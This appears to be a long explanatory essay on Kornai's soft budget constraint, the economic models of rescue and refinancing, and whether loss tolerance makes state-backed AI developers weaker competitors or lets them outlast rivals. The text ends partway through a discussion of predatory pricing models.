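# Soft budget constraints and loss-tolerant competition by state-backed firms

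## What a soft budget constraint is

A state-owned factory can lose money every year and never close, because the ministry above it pays the losses. Economists say such a factory has a soft budget constraint, meaning it can expect somebody else to cover its losses after they occur, and it behaves accordingly. A firm has a hard budget constraint when nobody will cover its losses, so it must shrink or close if they persist. The Hungarian economist János Kornai (1928–2021) first proposed the idea in 1976, with the state enterprises of socialist Hungary in mind. Economists have since found soft budget constraints in many other kinds of organisation, under capitalism as well as socialism, as Kornai recounted in *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014).

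In textbook economics, a budget constraint is the limit that a household's or firm's money sets on its spending. Whether this limit binds a firm becomes clear only over years, so a loss or a loan in a single year is little evidence either way. Kornai and Matits (1984), in *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, called the constraint hard if a firm must ultimately cover its expenses from its sales revenue. Such a firm may still borrow, because lenders will stop lending once its debts outgrow its sales. It may also pay heavy taxes, provided it cannot bargain over them.

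A budget constraint can be more or less soft. In an earlier article, also titled *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) treated the constraint as softer the more likely outside help seems.

### Hungary after 1968

Until 1968, central planners told Hungarian firms what to produce and rationed their inputs. A reform that took effect on 1 January that year abolished nearly all of these commands. Firms were now supposed to seek profit, and their workers received a share of it. Kornai's (1979) lecture *The Dilemmas of a Socialist Economy* reviews the reform's first ten years. Production grew by 5 to 6 per cent a year, yet the state did not fully liquidate a single loss-making firm. No firm went bankrupt even when world prices jumped in the 1970s and hit Hungary's open economy hard.

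A manager in trouble could change what the firm made and how, which was painful and might fail. The manager could instead send delegates to the capital to complain, or "cry" in Kornai's word, and use every personal and political connection to seek a subsidy, a tax allowance or an easy loan. Firms that sought this help gave up much of the independence the reform had given them.

Officials had their own reasons to listen. By Kornai's account, firms paid for only about a quarter of all investment entirely out of their own savings, and ministries, planners and banks were involved in the rest. When a new plant cost too much or its exports did not sell, everybody who had signed the plan preferred that nobody ask who was to blame, and covering the loss avoided that question. It also seemed unjust to punish workers for their firm's bad luck. One firm might have inherited old machinery, or have to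 sell at a low price that the authorities had set, while a luckier firm earned good profits with no better work. Kornai shared that feeling and counted the end of unemployment as a great historical achievement, but he objected that a guarantee of survival also removed a manager's reason to take care.

The lecture relied on observation and argument. Five years later, Kornai and his colleague Ágnes Matits analysed the accounts of all Hungarian state firms for 1975 to 1980 (1,636 firms in the final year). They calculated each firm's "original profit", meaning what it would have earned if the state had neither taken money from it nor given it any that year. By this measure, 24 per cent of firms made a loss in 1980. The share was 2.3 per cent in the official balance sheets and 0.18 per cent, or about three firms, after all taxes and subsidies. Redistribution also reduced the number of firms with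 a profit above 30 per cent of their assets, from 168 to 8.

Profit also had little to do with which firms survived. More than a fifth of firms would have lost money permanently without the state's help, but the number that the authorities closed or merged over the period equalled only 6.5 per cent of the number that survived, and these were mostly not the worst performers. In light industry in 1978, firms about to disappear had an average original profitability of 21.5 per cent, against 8.8 per cent for the survivors. Kornai and Matits found only two exceptions among the industrial branches where closures or mergers occurred, mining in 1978 and food in 1979. Profit had just as little to do with investment. The correlation between a firm's original profitability and its investment in later years never exceeded 0.11 in either direction.

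The state set many of the prices behind these profit figures, so a firm with an original loss might have been doing useful work at a bad price. Kornai and Matits warned that their measure did not capture efficiency. But the data do show that the authorities, not profit or loss, decided a firm's fate.

### From soft budgets to shortage

Kornai built a theory of the whole socialist economy on this observation in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). VoxEU's *János Kornai 1928-2021* summarises the argument. Managers nearly always want to expand. A firm that must pay its own way stops when another machine or worker would cost more than it brings in. A firm that can pass its losses to the state has much less reason to stop, and higher prices hardly discourage it. When most firms behave like this, their demand for materials, machines and labour exceeds what the economy can supply. The shortages then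 change how everybody else behaves, including consumers and planners. Kornai's lecture had already described how a chronic labour shortage would make a workshop manager think twice before dismissing a careless worker, since a replacement might never appear.

In his 1986 article, Kornai said only that soft budgets can produce excess demand, and hence shortage, under certain conditions. *The Kornai effect and soft budget constraints* (1995) worked out some of those conditions mathematically, for subsidies at a fixed rate, at a random rate, and at a random rate that the firm can influence through its own conduct. A soft budget therefore does not automatically increase a firm's demand for inputs.

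*János Kornai* (Maskin, 2022), a memorial by an economist who worked with Kornai on the subject, lists several other causes of shortages. Wasteful firms produce less for consumers. Officials may keep goods scarce because rationing gives them power. The economist Yingyi Qian proposed in 1994 that a planner deliberately holds consumer prices down to create shortages, because poor-quality enterprises need the same goods as inputs and the shortages keep them from starting up. Kornai's account of the single firm, which responds weakly to prices and readily overspends, is the part of his theory that applies most easily to economies without central planning.

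### How funders rescue firms, and why

A soft budget constraint always involves an organisation that runs losses and a funder (a ministry, bank, parent company or investor) that decides whether to cover them. In *Miękkie ograniczenia budżetowe*, the Polish edition of his 2014 essay, Kornai stressed that the two are not equals in the way a buyer and a seller are. The firm depends on the funder's favour, and keeping it takes some of the effort that might have gone into customers.

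*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, a 2003 survey by Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland, sorts the means of rescue into three groups. Fiscal means are cash subsidies and taxes that the state reduces, postpones or forgives. Credit means are loans that an ordinary lender would refuse or call in. Kornai and Matits noted that a loan at a normal interest rate is still soft if the bank never insists on repayment. Indirect means are tariffs against foreign rivals, bans on new competitors, and permission to charge more. An indirect rescue may not appear in the state's budget, because customers pay for it. Funders rarely lack instruments. Hungary's Ministry of Finance, for example, counted 228 separate measures in 1982 that shaped the size or use of firms' profits.

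The same survey gives six motives for rescue:

- The funder wants to recover money already spent. A bank lends again to a half-built plant because a finished plant will repay something and an abandoned one nothing.
- The funder feels responsible for the firm, as a parent does for a child. A ministry supports an enterprise that it founded because letting it fail would seem a betrayal.
- Politicians fear the voters or the street. A government keeps a steelworks open because closure would put a whole town out of work.
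- Officials protect their reputations. The person who approved a bad investment goes on paying so that nobody has to record a failure.
- Collapse would spread. A state saves a large manufacturer because its unpaid suppliers would fail next.
- Somebody is corrupt. A manager shares the subsidy with the official who grants it.

Economists disagree about how much each motive matters. Kornai gave great weight to the parental motive, which he called paternalism. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* argues that other forces are stronger. Guriev (2018), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, uses the reputation motive to explain why governments in more recent economies fail to sell state firms that perform badly. A sale would reveal the size of the loss and expose the official in charge, so the official keeps the firm afloat and gambles on a recovery. This fits what Kornai had seen in Hungary,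 where shared responsibility for investment gave everyone involved something to hide.

The first motive on the list is the only one that requires neither politics nor sympathy. A funder that cares only about money may rescue a firm to recover what it still can, so private funders can create soft budget constraints too. Such a funder would gain if it could credibly promise never to rescue its firms, because they would then take more care. But everyone can foresee that once a firm has failed, rescuing it will be cheaper than letting it go. Economists call this a commitment problem.

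### Why expectation matters

According to Kornai's 2014 essay, a soft budget constraint exists if and only if an organisation in trouble counts on help and lets that belief guide its decisions. The belief usually comes from seeing others in the same position receive help. Vahabi's *The Soft Budget Constraint* ties Kornai's concept to firms that survive persistent losses and excludes single bailouts.

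Suppose a firm can build a plant for 100 million that is equally likely to bring in 150 million or only 20 million. The firm would either gain 50 million or lose 80 million, an average loss of 15 million, so it will not build if it must bear its own losses. But if its managers think there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that a ministry would cover the whole loss, the plant looks profitable to them and they build it, even though the plant is the same and the ministry has not yet paid anything. If the ministry instead covers a loss that came from some other cause, and no manager had foreseen its help, the rescue still costs the taxpayer money, but it cannot have influenced a decision the managers made before they knew of it, though it may well influence their next one.

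Kornai, in *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System*, compared the soft budget constraint to an insurance policy. The socialist state insured its firms against every loss in full, and a policyholder with full cover has little reason to prevent damage, a problem insurers call moral hazard. The comparison also explains why a few closures need not harden the constraint. About 26 Hungarian enterprises a year stopped operating between 1976 and 1982, but often for non-financial reasons, so other managers could not have learned from them that losses were dangerous.

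### Planned subsidy, patient capital and expected rescue

A firm's budget constraint is soft in Kornai's sense only when its managers expect a rescue, meaning they count on further money that nobody has promised if losses exceed the plan. Many firms lose money for years without a soft budget constraint. A bus company may run a rural route at a loss because the county pays it a fixed sum each year to do so. This is a planned subsidy, in which the county sets the amount and conditions in advance and the company bears any overspending. A drug developer may sell nothing for ten years while its investors pay for trials. These investors are supplying patient capital, which means they accept losses now for a later return, and they will stop if the trials fail.

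Planned subsidies, patient investment and rescues can look the same from outside, since in each case the accounts show a loss and someone else's money covering it. The differences appear when things go worse than planned, and even then one can turn into another. If a county covers a bus company's overspending three years running, the managers will learn to expect the same in the fourth. If drug trials fail and the investors keep paying because they cannot bear to write off what they have spent, their patient investment has become a rescue. Kornai, writing about Hungary after socialism, used rules to draw the line. He argued that a state could still help troubled firms, provided that the law specified who qualified and the help ended on a fixed date.

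All three raise a firm's loss tolerance, which is how much money its funders will lose, and for how long, before they stop funding it. The term applies whatever their reason for accepting the losses.

### State backing and the AI question

Governments back firms in several ways, some of which lead to rescue more easily than others. When the state fully owns a firm, it bears the losses and decides whether to close it. With a minority stake, the state risks only what it has invested unless it chooses to invest more, and private co-owners may refuse to do the same. A guarantee costs nothing until the firm defaults. The state then pays the lenders, who had less reason to examine the firm because of the guarantee. A state bank can lend where private banks would not, and can extend the loan when the firm fails to repay. Procurement, in which the government buys what the firm makes, is ordinary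 revenue unless the price rises with the firm's costs. It then starts to become a rescue. Prices rose this way in Hungary when the authorities adjusted them to suit the producer.

Firms with the same form of backing can face budget constraints that differ in softness. The Hungarian state owned both factories and farms, yet Kornai and Matits found that in 1980 profit before redistribution was strongly correlated with profit afterwards on state farms (0.73) but not in industry (−0.01). They suggested that state farms had taken on some habits of the cooperatives and private plots around them, where people worked for profit.

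The same uncertainty applies to state-backed AI developers, those that a government owns, part-owns, guarantees or finances on terms that private investors would not offer. They compete in a capability race, spending to build more capable models before others do. Much of the spending comes before the revenue, so a developer has to slow down or drop out if its funders lose confidence and stop investing. It is unclear whether state-backed developers could keep funding such a race at a loss after private investors had stopped.

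Kornai's work suggests that firms that expect rescue grow careless about costs and customers, so the state's money produces weak competitors. Alternatively, endurance may matter more than efficiency, and a developer whose funder tolerates losses may outlast better-run firms whose investors do not. Ownership may also matter very little, because private investors and rich parent companies fund losses for just as long when they expect a large enough return. The argument about carelessness applies only where managers expect a rescue, while the argument about endurance requires only loss tolerance, which a planned subsidy or patient capital can supply. A government that fixed its support in advance could in principle help a developer endure losses without making it careless, if the developer's managers believed that no more money would follow.

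## The case that expected rescue makes firms weak competitors

A manager whose bonus doesn't depend on how well the firm does gains nothing from working hard. The economist Mark Schaffer modeled this in 1989 as a game between a manager and a ministry. The manager decides how hard to work. The ministry then looks at the firm's results and, if they are poor, decides whether to rescue it. A rescue keeps the firm open and pays everyone as usual, including the manager.

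Suppose the bonus is $5,000 and the manager would pay $3,000 to avoid the effort of earning it, so hard work leaves the manager $2,000 better off. If the manager shirks, the firm falls short, and the ministry must either spend $4 million on a rescue or suffer $10 million of damage from a closure. It chooses the rescue, and the manager collects $5,000 for no effort. A manager who expected the ministry to refuse would work hard, since $2,000 is better than nothing, and no rescue would be needed. But the manager expects a rescue, knowing that once the firm has fallen short, refusing would cost the ministry $6 million more.

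Expected rescue also makes a firm less responsive to prices. Suppose a loss-making firm counts on the state to cover 80 cents of every further dollar it loses. When steel goes up by $100 a tonne, the firm bears only $20 of the increase, so it will forgo savings that cost between $20 and $100 a tonne, which a rival with a hard budget would make. Expected rescue also gives the firm a reason to lobby officials. A firm facing a loss of $80 million gains $8 million on average from anything that raises its chance of rescue by ten percentage points, so it will spend up to that much on lobbying, which does not improve the product. The Hungarian managers whom Kornai watched going to the capital to "cry" were therefore acting rationally.

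A firm may even choose to stay weak. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, describe a 1998 model by the economist Ilya Segal in which a monopolist could cut its costs for free but chooses not to. Suppose the cut would bring the firm a profit of $2 billion. Without it, the firm loses $1 billion, but the country is still $8 billion better off with the firm's output than without it, so the government would pay up to $8 billion to keep the firm running. If the firm can bargain for half of that, it receives $4 billion and has $3 billion left after covering its loss, which is more than it would earn by cutting costs. This works only if the government can't do without the firm. In an industry with many firms, the government needs to keep only some of them, and it probably won't subsidize one that stays weak on purpose.

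### How a poor project gets money twice

Schaffer's game explains why managers are lazy, but not where bad projects come from or, as Maskin and Xu point out, why refusing a rescue should be harder in a centralised economy than in a decentralised one. Dewatripont and Maskin's *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) addresses both questions with a model that most later work builds on.

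The model has two periods and two kinds of project. A good project finishes in one period, while a poor one needs two, and the funder must pay for each period. The entrepreneur knows which kind it is, but the funder finds out only after making the first payment. Entrepreneurs have no money of their own in the project. They benefit personally if it finishes, for example through a better reputation or funds they can divert to themselves, and they suffer if the funder abandons it halfway.

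Once a project has turned out to be poor, the funder can refinance it or liquidate it. Let I₁ be the cost of starting, I₂ the cost of refinancing, V everything the finished project is worth to the funder, and L what the funder gets by closing it. The funder refinances if

V − I₂ > L

but the project was worth starting only if

V > I₁ + I₂.

The refinancing condition omits the starting cost because the funder has already spent it. A project is therefore worth finishing, even though it was not worth starting, whenever V lies between I₂ + L and I₁ + I₂. The width of this range is I₁ − L, the part of the starting cost that the funder cannot recover. So the more a project spends early on things nobody else would buy, the wider the range of poor projects the funder will rescue. In Maskin and Xu's simplified version, each payment is one unit and closure recovers nothing, so the funder rescues any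 poor project that will return more than one unit, even if it returns less than the two units it costs.

After the first period, a rescue is cheaper for the funder than refusing one, so the funder is not committing the sunk-cost fallacy (throwing good money after bad), although people often explain such decisions that way. The harm comes earlier, when entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee the second payment and so apply for the first.

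An example in billions of dollars shows how much the type of funder matters. Starting a project costs 10, and refinancing it costs another 10. A poor project, once finished, returns 12 to its funder and brings benefits worth 2 to its managers and 3 to the wider economy. Closing it halfway recovers 3 from selling its assets and costs the managers 2. A government that cares about everybody counts all these gains and losses, while a profit-seeking lender counts only its own.

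| | If the project is refinanced | If the project is closed | Preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 12 + 2 + 3 − 10 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Refinance |
| Profit-seeking lender | 12 − 10 = 2 | 3 | Close |
| Managers | 2 | −2 | Refinance |

The government rescues the project, whereas the lender would close it. The project costs 20 and delivers 17 in total, so the country would have been 3 better off if nobody had begun it. The government keeps the bad project going because its concerns are wider than the lender's, even though those wider concerns would seem a reason to trust it with the decision.

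Managers with a poor project do not know whether their funder would rescue it or close it. If q is the chance of rescue, their expected payoff is 2q − 2(1 − q), which is positive when q is above one half. Below that, they do not submit the project. A funder can therefore attract poor projects even if it rescues only just over half of its failures.

The government would still fund projects under these conditions because some of them are good. Suppose a good project is worth 30 and needs only the first payment of 10, for a gain of 20. The government cannot tell good projects from poor ones at the start, so it must fund the whole pool or none of it. With a gain of 20 on each good project and a loss of 3 on each poor one, funding the pool pays if at least 3 in 23 projects are good, or about 13 per cent. If three out of ten proposals are good, the government spends 30 on those and 140 on the seven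 poor ones, and still comes out 39 ahead. If managers had believed that the government would close failures, they would have submitted only the three good projects, and the government would have spent 30 and come out 60 ahead. A state programme can thus have real successes and be worth having on balance, even though more than four fifths of its money goes to projects that should not exist.

The difference between the government and the lender in the table depends on the project's return. If the poor project returned 14 instead of 12, the lender would refinance it too, because refinancing would yield 14 − 10 = 4, more than the 3 it could recover by closing the project. The project would still cost more than it was worth. Private ownership of the funder therefore does not guarantee a hard budget.

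A profit-seeking funder does not solve the problem either if it cannot decide alone. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Li (1992) in which public ownership gives the enterprise a say in whether refinancing goes ahead. With the numbers in the table, closing the project would leave the lender 1 better off and the managers 4 worse off. The lender would gain too little to compensate the managers for agreeing to closure, so the project continues.

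Dewatripont and Maskin argued that dividing credit among several lenders can make a refusal to refinance believable, for reasons explained in a later section. They also argued that decentralised credit favours short-term returns too heavily, so it can keep out good projects that are slow to earn a return as well as bad ones.

### Why a soft funder turns down good ideas

Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, argue that a funder who cannot stop bad research will miss good research as well as waste money, because it tries to compensate by screening projects more strictly before funding them. In an earlier version, *Innovation and financial constraints centralised and decentralised economies* (1992), they write that innovation is "too-early-to know" at the start and "too-late-to stop" by the time anybody does know.

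Their model splits an innovation into stages. Before anything begins, the funder may pay experts and committees to assess the idea, which takes time. A research payment, I₁, follows. During this stage the innovators learn whether their project will be cheap or expensive to complete, but the funder does not. A development payment, I₂, comes next. A cheap project then finishes. An expensive one turns out to need a third payment, I₃. If pR is the revenue that a finished project can expect (its chance of success multiplied by what success would earn), an expensive project satisfies

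I₃ < pR < I₁ + I₂ + I₃.

It loses money as a whole, but once the first two payments have gone, the third is worth making.

Let the three payments be $2 million, $6 million and $8 million, and the expected revenue $12 million. A cheap project needs only the first two payments, so it makes 12 − (2 + 6) = $4 million. An expensive project that runs to the end needs all three and loses $4 million. Under a hard budget, innovators who discover that their project is expensive know that nobody will pay for the last stage. They stop at once, because having the project abandoned later would only hurt them, and the loss is limited to the $2 million spent on research.

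Suppose each kind of funder has 100 ideas, of which 40 would be cheap to develop and 60 expensive. In a mature science, experts know a lot and might approve 38 of the cheap projects and only 3 of the expensive ones. A hard funder, which can stop failures, makes $146 million from the approved list, and a soft funder, which cannot, makes $140 million, so the difference is small. In a young science, the experts are close to guessing and approve perhaps 22 of the cheap projects and 27 of the expensive ones. The soft funder would lose $20 million on that list, so it does better to fund nothing. The hard funder ignores the experts, pays for research on all 100 ideas, stops the 60 expensive ones, and makes $40 million. If research cost $0.5 million an idea and development $7.5 million, it would make $130 million, while the soft funder would still make nothing. This is why Qian and Xu find the greatest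 losses from soft budgets where prior knowledge is poor and early research is cheap.

The same weakness discourages a state from trying several approaches to one problem. If each approach has a 20 per cent chance of working, three have a 49 per cent chance of yielding at least one success, and ten have an 89 per cent chance. A funder can afford ten attempts if it stops the failures early. If it expects to carry every failure to completion, it will start fewer. Qian and Xu concluded in their 1992 version that such a funder would cut back most on small projects that are likely to fail.

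Qian and Xu offered the theory to explain why the Soviet bloc built high-quality rockets, aircraft and nuclear technology but did badly in computing. According to Maskin and Xu, the Soviet Union screened projects intensively before approving them. They say this worked reasonably well in aerospace, where engineers understood the relevant physics from the start, but badly in computing, where the science was still very new when development began.

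The theory fits these industries well, but the comparison covers only a few of them, and the theory came after the facts it explains. The industries also differed in other ways, notably in how much the armed forces wanted the results. Even in aviation, Soviet funders could evidently stop some research some of the time, despite their soft reputation. Harrison's *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure* follows an attempt between 1932 and 1939 to power aircraft with steam turbines. Sunk costs often kept the budgets of individual projects loose, much as the theory implies, but the authorities periodically tightened them.

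*Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a later paper co-authored by Xu, extends the claim to large private firms. It starts from Kornai's list of 87 revolutionary innovations made during the life of the Soviet Union, 86 of which came from capitalist economies. The paper argues that a large private corporation running a research project wholly in-house finds it as hard to stop as a socialist state does. It also finds that pharmaceutical firms with more research alliances with independent companies invented more new drugs. This is weak evidence that alliances help by making projects easier to stop, because successful firms may simply attract more partners. But if the argument is right, funders that cannot stop a project are at a disadvantage, and they include some large private firms.

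*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* reports that Chinese government venture funds prefer mature companies with larger registered capital more strongly than private funds do, which fits the screening part of the theory. A funder that finds it hard to stop supporting a failing company would choose this way, but so would an official who only wanted to avoid an embarrassing failure.

### The dispute over the cause

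Each funder in these models would like to refuse a rescue but cannot credibly commit to doing so. *Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) instead models a bargain between managers and a politician who has no wish to refuse. Suppose a minister wants a state firm to employ 1,000 people it does not need, at a cost to the firm of $30 million a year. The minister arranges a $35 million subsidy from taxpayers. The firm gains $5 million, the minister gains the workers' political support, and both would willingly repeat the deal the next year. Managers may also bribe politicians not to interfere. Both subsidies and bribes can therefore arise from bargaining, without any failure of commitment.

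Maskin and Xu reply that political motives fit into the Dewatripont-Maskin model. If the funder cares about employment as well as profit, as the government in the worked example does, it has a stronger incentive to refinance. This explains a politician who fears a closure, but not really the politician in Shleifer and Vishny's account, who wanted the surplus workers from the beginning and would keep paying for them even with a perfect ability to commit. The difference matters a lot in practice, because rules that make a second payment difficult would help a funder who regrets its rescues, while a minister who wanted the surplus workers would look for a way round them. The choice between the theories matters less for the firm's strength as a competitor, since a firm with 1,000 idle workers and a firm with seven poor projects both have high costs.

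Robinson and Torvik's *A Political Economy Theory of the Soft Budget Constraint* combines the two ideas. Entrepreneurs have little reason to believe a politician who promises them money after an election, because they will already have voted. A half-built project makes the promise believable, because it will still be worth refinancing after the election and the politician will be unable to refuse. Entrepreneurs who stand to gain therefore have a reason to vote for that politician. On this account, soft budget constraints persist because they are useful to the politicians who could abolish them.

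*The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* traces the problem to the mechanics of Soviet-type planning rather than to sympathy or votes. Planners used the method of material balances, in which they listed the sources and users of each good and made supply match use. If a loss-making plant supplied bearings to fifty factories, closing it left all fifty without a planned supply. The article contends that such a system cannot close enterprises merely because they lose money, whether or not officials feel like parents towards them, as Kornai believed they did.

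Hungary's loss-making firms went on surviving after the 1968 reform abolished most of the planners' commands, which suggests that planners' allocation of goods was not the whole cause of soft budgets. Material balances may well have created the habit of rescue, but something else kept it going. The argument is still a useful warning for market economies, because a government can come to depend on one supplier without any plan. A state firm that is the only domestic source of something the country needs is in much the same position as the bearings plant.

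Vahabi objects to the concept itself, arguing that economists use "budget constraint" in three incompatible senses. For the American economist Robert Clower, it was a rule of rational planning that applies to everyone: people do not plan to buy more than they expect to be able to pay for. For Kornai, it was a fact about behaviour that varies with institutions, and his managers were trying to survive rather than to maximise anything. In the models of Dewatripont and Maskin and of Shleifer and Vishny, it results from the choices of people who calculate and maximise. Evidence that Hungarian managers relied on subsidies to survive therefore does not show that they reasoned like the entrepreneurs in the models.

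Vahabi also finds an inconsistency in Kornai. Kornai observed soft budgets in real socialist firms but took his idea of a hard budget from the theory of perfectly competitive markets, then measured the real firms' inefficiency against that ideal. Any actual firm would look inefficient by that standard. The criticism does not affect the logic of the refinancing condition, which does not require a perfect market, but it limits how far one can take the conclusion that state-backed firms are weak competitors. The fair comparison is with their actual private rivals, some of which also have patient owners or careless lenders.

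Vahabi adds that in one branch of contract theory a soft budget can be an efficient way to encourage innovation. Maskin and Xu describe a different model, by Bai and Wang (1998), in which softness is also desirable. A state hires an agency to pick projects, cannot see how hard it works, and pays it by results. Making the agency complete a few projects that it expects to lose money lowers its fee. This hurts a lazy agency, whose fee is already low, more than a diligent one, so it makes laziness less attractive. But the state in this model chooses the softness in advance and could do otherwise, which makes it closer to a planned subsidy than to a rescue. The model therefore gives little reason to think that softness helps a government that cannot refuse to rescue firms.

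### What the argument implies for frontier AI

Applied to AI, the argument suggests that a state-backed developer whose managers count on rescue will buy more computing hardware than it needs, bargain less over the price, begin training runs with poor prospects, and assign its most persuasive staff to lobbying the ministry. The funder's willingness to rescue failures depends partly on what the money has bought. It can recover some of the money spent on chips and data centres by selling them to other companies, but not what went into electricity and salaries for a disappointing model. In the refinancing condition, resaleable hardware raises L and so narrows the range of bad projects that are worth rescuing, at least for a funder that cares about the money.

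Qian and Xu's theory suggests that state-backed AI developers will follow an established method closely but be slow to find its replacement, because their funders will have backed too few unusual ideas. Much of AI development consists of doing known things on a larger scale, and a committee can judge proposals for such work about as well as Soviet experts could judge an aircraft. The search for a new kind of model is more like computing in its early years, when proposals were hard to judge in advance.

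Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, reach a similar conclusion about China. They grant that a party-state can mobilise resources for isolated successes such as Sputnik or the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. But they write that capital goes into state-directed projects at the expense of open-ended discovery, and that government borrowing for AI and chips has deepened worries about chronic soft budget constraints. Two things weaken this as evidence for the theory. Most of their case rests on other handicaps, including weak consumer demand and a shortage of computing power (they put America's share of the world total at about 75 per cent and China's at 15), which would hold back a Chinese developer even if it faced a hard budget constraint. And DeepSeek, which they use as an example of what state power can produce, began as an offshoot of a private hedge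 fund.

AI may also avoid part of the problem because its results arrive quickly. A developer can try an idea on a small model, score it on standard tests, and know within days or weeks whether it seems to work. In Qian and Xu's model, the funder doesn't learn that a project is expensive until the development money has been spent. If it found out right after the research stage, even a funder that couldn't commit to stopping would stop, because in the example above finishing would cost another $14 million and bring in $12 million. Early measurement works here because most of the money is still unspent. If research had cost $6 million and development $2 million, finishing would cost only $10 million more, and the funder would continue despite knowing that the project was expensive, because it would still bring in $12 million. Quick tests therefore help most when a cheap trial comes before an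 expensive training run, and least when the state has already built the data centre.

Small trials do not always predict what happens at full scale, and a test score is not a forecast of revenue. Better information can also weaken a manager's incentive to work. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Faure-Grimaud (1996) of a regulated firm whose regulator can divert money to save a failing project, in a way that no contract can settle beforehand. As long as the regulator cannot tell which projects will fail, rescuing all of them is too expensive, so the manager has to work. Once a stock market opens, the regulator can tell from the share price in advance whether the project is in trouble, and can step in only when needed. The manager knows this, and effort collapses. Frequent, public measurements of an AI developer's progress could have the same effect, because a government anxious not to fall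 behind would know exactly when to send more money.

Such a government would also value the finished product differently. In the worked example, the poor project was a mistake because its benefit to the wider economy was only 3. At 6 it would break even, and above that it would be worth starting. If a capable domestic model does make a country safer, some apparent rescues of AI developers are sound purchases. But nobody can measure a strategic benefit the way an accountant measures a loss, so any developer that runs out of money can make the same argument, and managers who know this have good reason to expect it to succeed.

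In the models, the state-backed developer gets less for each dollar, but it could still beat its rivals if it has enough more to spend. A developer that wastes 40 per cent of a $50 billion budget still puts $30 billion to good use, which is more than a careful competitor's entire budget of $25 billion.

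## The case that tolerance of losses lets state-backed firms outlast rivals

Two ferry companies run the same crossing, which has enough passengers for only one. Each loses $5 million a year while both sail, but a company that had the crossing to itself would own a business worth $40 million. Economists call this a war of attrition, after a model that the biologist John Maynard Smith devised in the 1970s for animals that display at each other until one gives up. Staying another year costs $5 million, so a company should stay as long as it sees at least a one in eight chance that its rival will quit within the year and leave it the $40 million business.

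Suppose a ministry owns one of the ferries, and everybody knows that it will cover the losses forever. The private company cannot outlast it, so it should leave at once, even if its boats are faster and cheaper to run. The ministry then wins the crossing with almost no losses. Its inability to refuse a rescue, which hurt it in Schaffer's game between a manager and a ministry, helps it here because a threat to stay is most believable when the ministry cannot stop paying. But if the private company doubts this commitment, it will wait, and the ministry will have to cover losses for years to convince it.

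### Who makes the argument about AI

People who apply this reasoning to AI mostly have China in mind, and several of them begin with a stock-market crash. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, a 2025 comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes a scenario in which investors lose faith in American developers that cannot show a route to profit. The developers shrink, raise their prices and turn to military contracts for steady income. China is then "in a unique position to endure", because its developers draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital and have favoured cheap, practical models. They win the customers whom the Americans can no longer afford to serve, especially in developing countries, where each additional system built on a Chinese model makes switching more expensive. The comment presents this as only one hypothetical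 future. It also assumed that language models had reached a plateau, which progress in 2026 has disproved, but investors can lose patience with an industry even while its products are improving.

*The asymmetric fallout* (2026), a guest column in the Indian magazine *The Week*, argues that state-directed investment "insulates" China from the worst of a market correction but leaves the country's dependencies exposed. It also argues that American military AI programmes would survive a crash because their budgets do not follow share prices. If so, some American funding can tolerate losses too.

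*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, offers five explanations for why Chinese developers publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone may download and run. One is that China can afford it. Capital controls stop Chinese households from investing abroad, so their savings stay in state-dominated banks and give the government "a virtually limitless pool of artificially cheap capital". Another is that free models reduce what American developers can charge, and with it their ability to pay for the next round of research. On this account, China's free models make its rivals run out of money sooner. However, the paper's first explanation is that Chinese models cost far less to train than American ones. If that is the main reason, China needs no unusual tolerance of losses.

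Carnegie scholar Leia Wang, who interviewed venture investors and others in the Chinese industry, expects in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that Beijing will keep funding AI for as long as the money produces a growing industry with internationally competitive champions. Individual companies have no such assurance, and roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. The state funds nominally have horizons of 15 to 20 years, but the local officials who help direct the money change posts every three to five years and want results before then. A whole industry can therefore have a high loss tolerance while most of its firms face fairly hard budget constraints. This would give a state much of the ability to outlast rivals through losses, with less careless spending, provided that local officials do not cut off funding too early.

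### Long purses and nervous investors

The war-of-attrition model includes little detail about where the money comes from. In 1966 the economist Lester Telser offered a financial version, known as the long-purse argument. Suppose an established firm has $30 billion in reserve and a newcomer has $10 billion, and a price war costs each of them $5 billion a year. After two years the newcomer has nothing left, while the established firm still has $20 billion and the market to itself, so a newcomer that foresees this outcome will not enter.

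But if the newcomer is the better firm, it can show its investors that it will make money once the price war ends, and they will lend it enough to survive. The established firm, foreseeing this, will not start the war. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan explain in *Predatory Pricing* that economists gave up the simple deep-pocket story for this reason, except in certain regulated industries. A large predator also loses money on more sales than its small victim does, as the economist John McGee pointed out in 1958.

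Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, defended the idea by explaining why investors might refuse to lend to a good firm. Investors often cannot tell whether poor results come from a price war, bad luck or a lazy manager, so they threaten to stop funding the firm after a bad year. The threat gives the manager a reason to work hard, but it also gives rivals a reason to cause a bad year by cutting prices.

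Suppose a start-up has a 25 per cent chance of a bad year, and its investors will abandon it after one. A larger rival could raise that chance to 50 per cent by cutting its prices, at a cost of $6 billion. If the start-up's exit is worth $40 billion to the rival, the extra 25 percentage points are worth $10 billion, so the rival cuts its prices. If the investors instead promised to carry on after half of all bad years, the price cut would add only 12.5 points to the chance of exit, worth $5 billion, and the rival would not make it. But the start-up's manager would then have less to fear from a bad year. The best contract in Bolton and Scharfstein's model balances this weaker discipline on the manager against the protection from price cuts.

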